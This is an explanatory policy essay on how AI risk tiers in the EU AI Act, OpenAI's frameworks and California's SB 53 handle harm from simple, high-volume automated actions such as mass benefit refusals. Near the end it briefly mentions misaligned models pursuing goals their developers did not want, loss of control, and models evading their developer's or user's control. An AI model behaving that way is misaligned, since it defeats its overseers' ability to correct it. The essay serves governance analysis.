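# AI risk tiers and the harm done by simple, high-volume automated actions

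## What a risk tier sorts by, and how small harms add up

Laws, regulators' guidance and company policies sort AI systems into risk tiers, which carry different duties. The bottom tier usually carries none, while developers of systems near the top may have to test them, guard them against theft or keep them off the market. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes tiers as categories based on expected harm, with the response to each decided in advance, and uses nuclear power and aviation as models. Nobody can examine every system closely, so tiers determine which ones get close attention.

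One criticism of current tiers is that they direct attention to impressive systems and neglect simple ones that act directly and very often. A company that tests for dangerous abilities would put a language model in a high tier if it could help a malicious chemist design a weapon. A script of a few hundred lines that checks benefit payments against a rule and refuses a million of them a year would score nothing on such a test. But if the rule is wrong, people don't get money they are owed, and the refusals continue at the same pace until someone notices.

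Whether tiers underweight the script depends on what they sort by, and on how the harm from many small errors adds up.

### Four things a tier can sort by

Companies that build the strongest AI models mostly sort them by capability, meaning what a model can do under test. Their published frontier safety frameworks are policies for testing models for dangerous abilities and responding when those abilities appear. The frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Caputo and colleagues say the method is popular because it is easy, since testers can count successes on set tasks without estimating how likely any harm is. They also list its weaknesses: a model can be strong at one task and poor at a similar one, a test shows only the least a model can do, and the score leaves out what happens if a safeguard fails.

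Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is easier still to measure. The European Union's 2024 AI Act uses it for general-purpose models. Under Article 51, in the European Commission's current text, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk. Compute is a rough stand-in for capability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, would use it only as a first filter. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would use it to set a model's minimum tier but never its maximum, because better training methods keep getting more ability out of the same compute.

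The Act places systems in its high-risk class, which carries the main duties, according to their intended use. That use is the purpose the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, such as helping a court interpret the law. A weak system and a strong one with the same stated purpose start in the same class. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, but Koessler and colleagues point out that the boundaries between the Act's classes do not follow those two quantities.

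Some guidance on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out steps themselves using software tools, treats the complexity of the task as a risk factor. *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the legal publisher Conventus Law, lists it among the risk factors in Singapore's guidance, along with reversibility and autonomy. The newer edition, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, adds the complexity of the system as a whole. Article 6 of the EU AI Act applies the same idea in reverse by allowing a listed system to leave the high-risk class if it performs "a narrow procedural task".

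None of these four measures how often a system acts, but volume can still matter indirectly. For example, when the Commission considers adding a use to the Act's list, Article 7 requires it to weigh how widely the system is used and whether the harm could reach many people.

### Actions and what they leave behind

An action is a step that changes something outside the software. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents from chatbots by their ability to take such steps, as agents can write files, commit code and call other programs. A simple action, such as deleting a record, sending an order or refusing a claim, needs little skill and takes effect directly.

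Volume is how many times an action happens in a given period. A share that sounds tiny can hide a large count. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company examined 998,481 tool calls by agents running on its models and judged 0.8 per cent of them irreversible. That is about 8,000 actions. (The count is rough, since Anthropic's own model did the sorting and some of the calls may have been simulations.)

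Severity is how much harm one event does. Euros measure a lost payment well enough, but they are a poor measure of a loss of privacy or an unfair trial. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) suggests ranking such harms from less to more serious instead. The euro figures below are invented, only to show the arithmetic.

Reversibility is whether someone can restore the state that existed before an action, and how much money or effort that takes. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever is responsible for the action must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A wrongly refused benefit fails the last condition. The agency can pay the money a month late,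 but by then the claimant may have borrowed to cover the rent. Waghmare and Sufi call the late payment compensation rather than restoration. They also treat severity separately, because even an action that someone can compensate for may do serious harm in the meantime.

A shared fault is one error that makes many actions fail in the same way. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a bank whose staff build their agents on a common platform. If the template that sets access rights grants too much access, every agent has the same flaw, and an assessment of any single agent would miss it.

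### Errors that happen independently

When errors are scattered and unrelated, a standard formula gives the average loss:

expected loss = number of actions × chance of error per action × loss per error

Set the script beside a single large automated task that runs once a year.

| | One task a year | A million refusals a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error per action | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
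| Loss per error | €1,000,000 | €500 |
| Average loss per action | €10,000 | €0.05 |
| Average loss per year | €10,000 | €50,000 |
| Chance of at least one error in the year | 1% | practically 100% |

Measured per action, the large task looks 200,000 times as dangerous as a refusal. Measured per year, the script does five times as much harm as the large task. Gasiola and colleagues describe the same effect in social media, where any one post does little harm to a user's mental health but many posts together may do a great deal. They add that a provider who assesses its own system can choose the unit that gives the lower figure.

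The probability of an error per year does not capture volume well, because a probability cannot exceed one. The script is practically certain to make some error this year, and the same would be true at ten times the volume. An assessor using a risk matrix, the grid of likelihood against severity that Caputo and colleagues recommend where the data allow it, can therefore overlook volume unless they add up the small harms and enter the total as severity. Older industries use different units. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation limit of one failure that prevents safe flight and landing per billion flight-hours, and a British nuclear limit on the risk of killing a member of the public of one in 10,000 per plant per year. The aviation limit allows more accidents as airlines fly more, while the nuclear limit stays the same however much power the plant produces.

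Averages also leave out information, much of which favours watching the severe case. In most years the script makes between 80 and 120 errors, so its owner can budget for €40,000 to €60,000. The large task costs nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 million in the remaining one, which might close the firm. A rare disaster can also have the higher average. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of €1 trillion in damage averages €1 million a year, twenty times the script's figure. But nobody can measure a chance like that, so the average depends on a guess. Gasiola and colleagues observe that multiplying probability by severity would label many extreme but unlikely harms as minor. They argue that the EU Act works "severity-first" instead, picking out severe harms and then considering probability. Under that approach, a €500 harm may drop out before anyone considers how often it happens.

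People can stand between an error and its effect, and the formula needs a term for them. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss per decision as

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

where F is a failure, H is harm, S is its severity and A is the degree of automation. The middle term is the chance that a failure gets through to harm, and human checks lower it. Suppose a clerk reviews every refusal and catches nine errors in ten. The yearly loss drops from €50,000 to €5,000. At one minute per refusal, though, the review takes 16,667 hours, and at €20 an hour the agency spends about €333,000 to save €45,000. Cheap actions in bulk will often go unchecked for this ordinary reason. Among AI agents the pattern currently runs the other way: Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest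 tasks and in 67 per cent on highly complex ones. But nearly half of those calls came from software engineering, which may not resemble a benefits office.

### One fault, many failures

Linked errors make the yearly harm vary more without changing its average. The script's error rate of one in 10,000 could come from scattered misreadings, about a hundred every year. It could also come from a rule that works in 9,999 years out of 10,000 and makes every refusal a mistake in the remaining year. Both average €50,000 a year, but the linked version's bad year costs €500 million. Weaker links also increase the variation. If the errors in any two of N refusals have the same correlation ρ, the variance of the total is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. With a million refusals and a correlation of only 0.001, the standard deviation of the yearly harm grows from €5,000 to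 about €158,000.

Once a shared fault is present, a different formula describes the damage:

damage = actions per minute × minutes until stopped × loss per action

A million refusals spread evenly over a year come to 1.9 a minute. If every one is wrong and costs €500, the damage is about €950 a minute. It exceeds the script's average annual loss of €50,000 after 53 minutes and reaches €1.37 million after a day. Few real faults affect every action, so these figures are an upper limit. A fault that affects a tenth of refusals does a tenth of the damage.

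The cost of a shared fault depends on how fast the system acts and how long the fault lasts, rather than on the measured error rate. A test last month in which the script got 9,999 of 10,000 refusals right is almost no guide to the cost of a faulty update this morning. If the agency runs all its refusals in one eight-hour night, the expected-loss formula still gives €50,000, but a shared fault now costs over €1 million a minute. Slow systems can do as much harm if the fault lasts. At 1.9 refusals a minute, an error that nobody notices for thirty days costs €41 million. A wrong refusal may be easy to miss, since each one reaches a single person who may well assume it is correct.

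This is why Srivastava and Sah stress how quickly operators detect a failure, whether they can override the system and how long the off switch takes to work. Their model is theoretical and assumes that the chance of failure doesn't depend on how much a firm automates, though they concede that a higher volume of decisions may bring out more unusual cases. Even without the model, stopping a shared fault an hour sooner prevents an hour of losses.

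Volume can also make harm harder to reverse. A clerk who needs ten minutes to correct one refusal needs about 457 hours to correct a day's worth. If a single command can restore all the records from a backup, the work hardly grows with the number of records, although restoring them may erase whatever people entered since the backup. Waghmare and Sufi saw this happen in their file experiments, where restoring a saved copy brought back the original text and erased a later edit.

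### The claim takes a different form for each regime

The EU's high-risk class depends on a system's use, not its capability, so the complaint that regulators look only at clever models does not apply to it. A benefits system with very modest abilities can be high-risk if its provider intends it for a listed use. A case against the Act has to rest on the uses missing from the list, the exemption for narrow tasks, or the definition of an AI system. Under Article 3, an AI system must infer from its input how to produce its output. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* confirms that some automated decision-making systems fall outside the Act, and a script that only applies fixed rules may be one of them.

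The claim applies more directly to frontier safety frameworks and the Act's compute threshold. Refusing a payment takes no ability that a capability test would measure, so no number of refusals would push a model over a threshold. Whether that is a fault depends on what the companies wrote the frameworks to prevent. The claim applies most directly to guidance that treats complexity as a risk factor, because under that guidance simplicity is a reason for less concern. But Singapore's framework also considers how reversible an agent's actions are and how autonomous the agent is, and a simple action can score badly on both.

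## The EU AI Act: classified by use, exempted for simplicity

The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* distinguishes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices outright, including social scoring and, since December 2026, apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. Providers may sell high-risk systems but must meet the Act's main duties. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties, and the rest carry none. In its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

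The high-risk duties would suit the hypothetical benefits script, which refuses a million payments a year. Under Article 14, a human overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 15 requires the provider to make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and Article 9 requires it to keep managing the risks for as long as the system is in use. These measures reduce how long a fault shared across many decisions lasts, but they apply only to high-risk systems.

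### Two routes into the high-risk class

Only an AI system can be high-risk under the Act. Article 3(1) defines one as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings. The European Commission counts seven elements in the definition, but most are easy to meet. Almost any program runs on a machine, has an objective and influences something. Learning after release is optional. A system is autonomous enough if it produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. So inference, which the Commission calls indispensable, is what separates AI systems from other software.

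An AI system can become high-risk in two ways. The first, under Article 6(1), applies to products such as toys, lifts and medical devices that are already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The AI system must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product law must require an outside body to assess the product.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this route in July 2026. Under the new Article 6(1a), a system is not a safety component if people use it solely for non-safety aspects of, for example, convenience, automation or service efficiency. Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A crude controller that repeats one step all day can therefore be high-risk if its failure would hurt people. Its provider can't claim an exemption because the task is simple, since the filter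 for narrow tasks doesn't apply on this route. But the Omnibus also moved machinery, where simple repeated actions are common, to the part of Annex I where sector laws apply and the AI Act mostly does not. The EU plans to write equivalent requirements into those sector laws later.

Benefit decisions and most other administrative uses come under Article 6(2) instead, which refers to the list in Annex III. The list has eight areas:

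- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Commission stresses that only the uses named within each area count. Under essential services, for example, these are deciding who gets public benefits, scoring individuals' credit, assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, and handling emergency calls.

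The closed list leaves out many simple actions that organisations repeat in bulk. The Commission's own examples of unlisted uses include scoring the creditworthiness of companies and an accounting firm's search for money laundering. A program that sends share orders, installs software updates or deletes a firm's old records has no obvious entry either, unless it is a safety component in infrastructure such as a power grid or a critical digital network. Most of these gaps follow from the Act's purpose of protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company refused a loan has less at stake than a family refused housing benefit. But a firm's system failures can also harm its customers and staff, and outside critical infrastructure the list mostly misses that kind of harm.

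The Act is strict about listed uses. The Commission says a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement, because the class depends on the intended use. That seems wise, since an agency that can't afford to review a million refusals properly will be tempted to review them in name only.

According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), whether an AI agent is high-risk also depends on its application domain, not its architecture. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that most agents count as AI systems but not necessarily as high-risk ones. They also say it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk class just by describing an agent's purpose in a way that falls outside Annex III.

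Under the Commission's draft position, a provider who presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, is treated as intending those uses too. A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't change this if the marketing contradicts it. Under Article 25, a customer who uses an ordinary agent for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties.

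### Software too simple to count as AI

The benefits script never gets as far as Annex III if people wrote all its rules. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, keeps out systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Commission's definition guidelines describe four kinds of software that stay outside:

- Basic data processing follows explicit human instructions, with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Examples are a database filter, an ordinary spreadsheet and a dashboard of sales figures.
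- Classical heuristics are rules of thumb, such as the fixed formula with which an old-fashioned chess program rates a position.
- Some tools speed up or approximate established methods of mathematical optimisation. They stay out even if they use machine learning, as when a satellite operator predicts traffic in order to share out bandwidth.
- Simple prediction means, for example, forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average, or estimating from past averages how long a customer will wait for support.

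The Act excludes systems that follow human-written rules because of how they reach their decisions, regardless of what those decisions do to people. The guidelines describe a decision as an output that takes effect without any human intervention. The benefits script makes a million of these a year and is still excluded.

Two programs could refuse everyone with an income above €1,412 a month, at the same speed, and still be classified differently. If an official typed in the limit, the program is basic data processing. If a machine-learning method picked the same limit from past cases, the program probably infers, because the Commission looks for inference mainly when developers are building a system.

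Even when people wrote a system's rules, it can be hard to tell whether the system counts as AI. The Commission counts expert systems as AI because they reason from knowledge that specialists have encoded. An agency's system with 3,000 eligibility rules could be an expert system or a basic data processing system, and the Commission says there is no automatic answer because it depends on the system's architecture and functionality. Architecture can therefore determine whether the Annex III list applies to a system at all, even though the list classifies systems by use.

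There is a reasonable case for leaving fixed rules out of the Act. One of the Commission's main arguments for it is that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, but anyone with access can read a fixed rule, and a court can strike it down. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has also restricted fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects since 2018, whatever the technology.

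This addresses the worry about opaque systems better than the worry about shared faults. Even if anyone can read a faulty rule, it keeps refusing 1.9 claims a minute until someone finds the error. The GDPR's right to contest a decision helps claimants only after they have been refused.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) also criticised the guidelines in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), published days after the definition took effect. One of its three objections concerns logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a claimant is eligible. The Commission lists it among the optimisation methods outside the definition. ICCL argues that the exclusion can only cover regression used to aid optimisation. The Commission itself distinguishes tuning how well a system runs from adjusting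 its decision-making model, and a regression used to judge people does the latter.

ICCL also argues that the guidelines contradict Recital 12 by classing some models that can infer as basic data processing. Under the recital, the capacity to infer takes a system beyond basic data processing. Finally, ICCL thinks neither the age of a method nor its performance should matter. The Commission accepts a long history of use as a possible sign that a system is basic, and it excludes a simple predictor from the definition "due to its performance", although it concedes that such a predictor may technically rely on machine learning.

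The version the Commission formally adopted in July 2025 still contains the disputed sentences. ICCL seems to have the better argument on regression, since the Commission's examples of it are weather models and satellites, not judgements about people. But a provider who wants to avoid the Act can still quote the sentence on regression without the examples, and regression is a common method in credit scoring.

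The performance clause probably exempts few systems in practice, because the guidelines' examples are all trivial forecasts. Read literally, though, it would exempt a system because it predicts no better than a basic rule, and a crude predictor that refuses people in bulk is more dangerous than a good one. The guidelines are not binding, so only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle either point.

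### The filter for narrow and preparatory tasks

A system that infers and whose use is on the list can still leave the high-risk class through the filter in Article 6(3) if the provider shows that it meets one of four conditions. According to Recital 53, a system that meets one of them typically doesn't materially influence a decision, and so doesn't pose a significant risk of harm. The Commission gives examples of each condition in its draft guidelines.

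Point (a) covers narrow procedural tasks, such as turning free text into structured data, sorting documents into categories or spotting duplicates. A school system may sort applications by the grade they are for, as long as it doesn't judge the applicants. A visa office may use a system to scan documents, make the text searchable, put each item in a fixed folder and mark exact duplicates. The exemption no longer applies if the system ranks documents in a way that evaluates them, hides any of them, labels them as more or less useful, or suggests what to do next.

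Point (b) lets a system improve the result of work a person has already finished. The system may polish a text, flag contradictions in a completed decision or link the conclusions to the evidence. It may not reach a substantially different answer or change anyone's rights or legal or economic position.

Point (c) covers systems that compare people's decisions with an earlier pattern, for instance to find anomalies in a teacher's grading or in officials' past eligibility checks. The Commission accepts that a system may play a more substantive role here than under the other conditions. But a person must complete the assessment before the system makes its comparison, and nobody may replace that assessment based on the system's output without a proper human review.

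Point (d) covers preparation for an assessment, including indexing, searching and linking files. A system may show a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance, but if it evaluates the particular claim or recommends an outcome, it is doing more than preparing.

Meeting one condition is enough for the exemption. Paragraph 88 of the draft rules out any separate assessment of whether the system poses a significant risk, or any risk, and acknowledges that "certain risks might remain". The provider assesses its own system, documents the assessment before release and registers the system in an EU database. The provider then has none of the high-risk duties. Under the Omnibus, it must still register the system and state which condition it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its grounds or list the member states where the system is available.

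According to Gasiola and colleagues, lawmakers set the Act's tiers through an abstract assessment made in advance and left part of the concrete assessment to the provider. Neither assessment accounts for volume. All four filter conditions describe a kind of task, so a provider doesn't have to consider how many times a day its system will perform the task, how many people that will affect, or how soon anyone would notice a fault.

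The Commission suggests, as one example, that a system could count as narrow and procedural if it flags incomplete forms for return to the applicant. Suppose a benefits agency runs such a system on 5,000 forms a day (the figures are invented), then redesigns the form and moves one box to a place the system doesn't check, so that it flags every form. If the agency takes ten working days to notice, it will have sent back 50,000 valid claims, and at six minutes each its staff will need 5,000 hours to sort them out. By then, some applicants will have missed a deadline or a rent payment.

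Under Recital 53, a system has no material influence on a decision if it has no impact on the decision's substance. Sending back a valid form can delay a decision without changing its substance. This makes it harder for a regulator to argue that sending the form back influenced the outcome, though the argument is stronger near a deadline.

### How strictly the Commission reads the filter

The Commission wants providers to read these conditions more narrowly than the wording suggests, because the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also wants them read in light of the general requirement that the system not materially influence the decision. Attributing a score to the input data likely goes beyond a narrow procedural task. A specific recommendation on a case goes beyond a preparatory one, even if an official makes the final decision.

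Article 6(3) also denies the exemption to any listed system that profiles people. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, reliability or economic situation. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions and in doing so evaluates the recruiters. Without the profiling, it might have qualified for the exemption as a pattern checker.

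Sorting people by age or height, or rating shipments of goods at customs, doesn't necessarily count as profiling. But an AI system that decides who is too well off for a benefit would very likely be profiling claimants, because it evaluates each person's economic situation.

A provider also cannot keep the exemption by splitting a decision into small, harmless-looking steps. If several components together materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as one system, explicitly including agents that coordinate linked actions. For example, if one component reads payslips, another adds up the totals and a third drafts the refusal letter, the first two might pass as procedural by themselves, but they would share the class of the whole system. Only functions that a provider can genuinely separate from the decision keep their exemption.

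This is a strong rule against dividing a task, and it matters for agents because their work consists of many small steps. However, it adds up only the different steps in one person's case, not the same step repeated over a million cases.

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can check a provider's judgement. They may evaluate the system, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine a provider who misclassified a system to avoid them. No one knows yet how often they will use these powers, since the duties haven't started.

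So a provider can't exempt a mass refusal system on the ground that refusing is easy. The filter mostly exempts simple steps that come before a decision or alongside it. Errors in many of these steps are also easy to undo. Wrongly marking a document as a duplicate or filing it in the wrong folder leaves the document intact, and staff can correct the mistake as long as no decision rests on it. The returned form is a harder case because it reaches the applicant, who may act on it.

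### Where the Act does count people

The Act brings volume in at an earlier stage, when the Commission considers which uses belong on the list. Article 7 lets it add a use to Annex III without a new law, provided the use falls in one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least equal to that of the uses already there. To compare the risks, the Commission must weigh a set of criteria in Article 7(2). Several bear directly on simple, frequent actions:

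- how widely people use the system, or are likely to
- how intense the harm could be, and whether it could affect many people or fall mainly on one group
- how autonomously the system acts, and whether a person can override it
- how far people depend on the result without a reasonable way to opt out
- how easily someone can correct or reverse the result

The remaining criteria include documented harm, the kind of data involved, imbalances of power, the system's benefits and the protection other laws provide. The Act also bars the Commission from treating a result as easily reversible if it harms health, safety or fundamental rights. If an agency violated a fundamental right by wrongly refusing a benefit, paying it later would not make the refusal count as easily reversible.

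These criteria cover almost everything one would want to know about the benefits script. But the Commission applies them to types of use, and a provider who relies on the filter never has to apply them to its own system. The Commission also can't use them to extend the list beyond its eight areas. Share trading doesn't clearly fall under any of these, so adding it would probably take an amendment by the European Parliament and the Council. Within the areas, the Commission must review the list every year. It can also change the filter's conditions by the same kind of act, so a limit on volume might not need a new law.

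There are good reasons not to classify individual systems by volume. A provider must classify its system before release, when it may not know how many customers it will have. A threshold would tempt providers to spread customers over several near-identical products. One wrong decision can also ruin a family, even if the agency makes only ten a year. For listed uses, ignoring volume protects people, since a system used on forty asylum claims a year is subject to the same duties as one used on forty thousand. It is a problem only for systems that the filter exempts, where high volume might have been a reason to look again.

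General-purpose models, on which other companies build their products, have a separate tier. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A provider whose model exceeds the 10^25-operation threshold may still argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a smaller model, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Most of these concern the model itself: its number of parameters, training data, training compute, types of input and output, and test results, including its autonomy and the tools it can use. Others concern its reach, such as the number of registered end users. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

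The user count in Annex XIII doesn't measure how many actions a model takes. A firm that has a model draft one memo a week adds as much to the count as a firm that lets it make a million tool calls a day. Still, the number of firms that rely on a model is a fair indication of how far a fault in it would spread, and on this point Annex XIII comes closer to measuring volume than the filter does.

The duties that follow have less to do with simple actions. Under the Act's definition, a systemic risk must be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that every provider of a model with systemic risk who follows the Code of Practice, a voluntary compliance guide, must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

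Providers must also look for other risks and check them against the Act's criteria, which include a significant impact on the EU market and the potential to spread at scale. If thousands of agents built on one model began to delete records by mistake, the event could easily meet both. The required link to high-impact capabilities would be harder to show, because deleting a record takes hardly any ability. A provider could still argue that the link exists because nobody would trust a weaker model with access to the records.

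### Unfinished guidelines and postponed dates

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The definition of an AI system took effect on 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards on how to comply were late. According to European Parliament Research, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published one harmonised standard by October 2026.

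The guidelines on the filter are not final either. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. It extended the consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt the final text by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance software company Secure Privacy. No final version had appeared by early December, so the example of the returned form could still change. Like the guidelines on the definition, the final text won't bind the courts, but national authorities will probably use it as a starting point.

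Systems already in use have more time to comply, and some may never have to. Under the amended Article 111, an Annex III system on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 is subject to the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but no such deadline applies to systems for private firms. A lender that installs a credit-scoring model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design can keep using it on any number of applicants without the high-risk duties.

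## Frontier safety frameworks: thresholds set by capability and by severe harm

The EU's high-risk duties don't start until December 2027, but the companies that build the strongest models already sort them into tiers of their own. OpenAI published its first frontier safety framework in December 2023. The current version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from April 2025. OpenAI promised a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August 2026, but no third version had appeared by November.

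OpenAI's framework covers AI capabilities that could create new risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The benefits script falls far below that threshold. If each wrong refusal costs $500, it would take 200 million of them to cause $100 billion in damage. A script that makes a million refusals a year would need 200 years to reach that total, even if every refusal were wrong.

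OpenAI currently tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them with no human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical model.

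### The five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path to a severe harm, and frontier AI is what enables it.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt capability tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible threat model, meaning an account of how the harm would come about, ends in severe harm.
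- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with existing tools (those of 2021, say) and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

Suppose the benefits agency replaces its script with an agent built on a frontier model. The agent reads each claim and refuses a million a year, some of them wrongly. The causal path to harm is obvious, so the case would easily meet a requirement that the harm be plausible.

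Small losses at many agencies could in principle add up to severe harm under OpenAI's definition, which has no time limit and doesn't require the damage to come from one event. In practice, an agency with an error rate of one in 10,000 makes only about 100 errors a year, and it would take two million such agencies to do $100 billion of damage in a year.

The net-new criterion excludes the agent more clearly, because computers were refusing payments in bulk long before 2021. A firm that could never have afforded to write its own software can now have an agent process a million refunds, so someone could cite the criterion's wording on scale and cost to argue that mass errors at that price are new. OpenAI seems unlikely to accept this argument for refunds, because the harm is so familiar.

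The last criterion is hard to meet for harm that builds up slowly. If the agency wrongly refuses claims for a year, it can still pay them, so the harm is neither immediate at a severe scale nor beyond remedy. This is sensible in that a company has less need to prepare in advance for harm it will have time to correct. However, it relies on somebody noticing the harm, and it treats a late payment as a remedy, whereas Waghmare and Sufi would call it compensation. A fault that wiped the records of thousands of firms within an hour, including backups, would easily meet the criterion.

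Measurement is a less obvious obstacle. The potential for harm depends on things outside the model, which a test of the model can't measure. For example, the result of a capability test doesn't change when the agency doubles the number of claims or removes the step at which a clerk could stop the run.

Version 2 dropped persuasion, a category in Version 1, because OpenAI judged that it didn't fit the criteria. Persuasion may do little harm in one conversation but a lot across millions. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need solutions at the level of systems or society. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this unconvincing. Thezvi agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a societal response, but said that doesn't relieve OpenAI of its own part. The objection seems right about responsibility, but it doesn't solve the measurement problem, because a test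 of how persuasive a model is in one conversation is weak evidence of its effect across a country.

### Volume counts when attackers supply it

OpenAI's framework takes volume into account. It explains the High threshold in cybersecurity partly by the danger that a model could increase the volume of existing attacks. For biological and chemical weapons, its concern at the High level is that terror attacks with known agents would become more likely and more frequent. In both cases, a model reaches High by making a familiar harm easier to carry out and more common, which is close to the complaint about simple automated actions.

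Both of these risks involve people who mean to do harm. OpenAI also considers a misaligned model, one that causes harm by pursuing something its developers didn't want. A third possibility is an ordinary mistake repeated at speed. Some of OpenAI's safeguards against misaligned models, such as restricted permissions and systems that detect and block harmful actions, would also limit the harm from such mistakes. But the framework requires those safeguards only for models that have reached a capability threshold.

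A rise in use doesn't obviously require OpenAI to test a model again. OpenAI's framework applies to new frontier models, to agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and to significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model. The framework's examples of such changes are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make it work) and adding significant new features. A hundredfold increase in the number of actions isn't among them. Smaller models that OpenAI derives from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures, and a firm would choose a cheap small model for a million routine decisions.

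### One incident or a million

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with new laws on frontier AI. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The newer document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". These thresholds are much lower than those in the Preparedness Framework, and the dollar threshold is at least a hundred times lower.

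The figures come from California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, usually known as SB 53. The act also counts serious injuries towards the 50. And it counts an incident only if the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
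- evades the control of its developer or user

If AI agents handling payments made a million separate errors in a year, each costing somebody $2,000, the total would be $2 billion, twice the limit. But the largest single incident would be $2,000, which is 500,000 times too small. If one faulty update caused all million errors, a lawyer could argue that they were a single incident. SB 53 has no definition of "single incident" that would settle the point.

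| How people lose $2 billion | One incident? | On SB 53's list? | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million unrelated errors of $2,000 in a year | No | No | No |
| One faulty update that causes the same million errors in a day | Arguably | Probably not | Probably not |
| An unsupervised agent that steals $2,000 from each of a million accounts in one operation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even if the faulty update counted as a single incident, it would fall outside the law's list of conduct, because paying the wrong person by mistake isn't theft, and an agent that follows a bad instruction hasn't escaped anyone's control. The list therefore excludes more simple automated harm than the phrase "single incident" does. Deleting the phrase would make little difference to the cases in the first two rows.

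OpenAI's wording is slightly looser than the law's. Its definition "includes" foreseeable risks of severe harm, "including" those from a single incident, so a loss spread across many incidents might in theory qualify. But the document covers four categories (cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control), and payment errors don't belong to any of them. The EU's code of practice assigns the same four risks to the most powerful general-purpose models.

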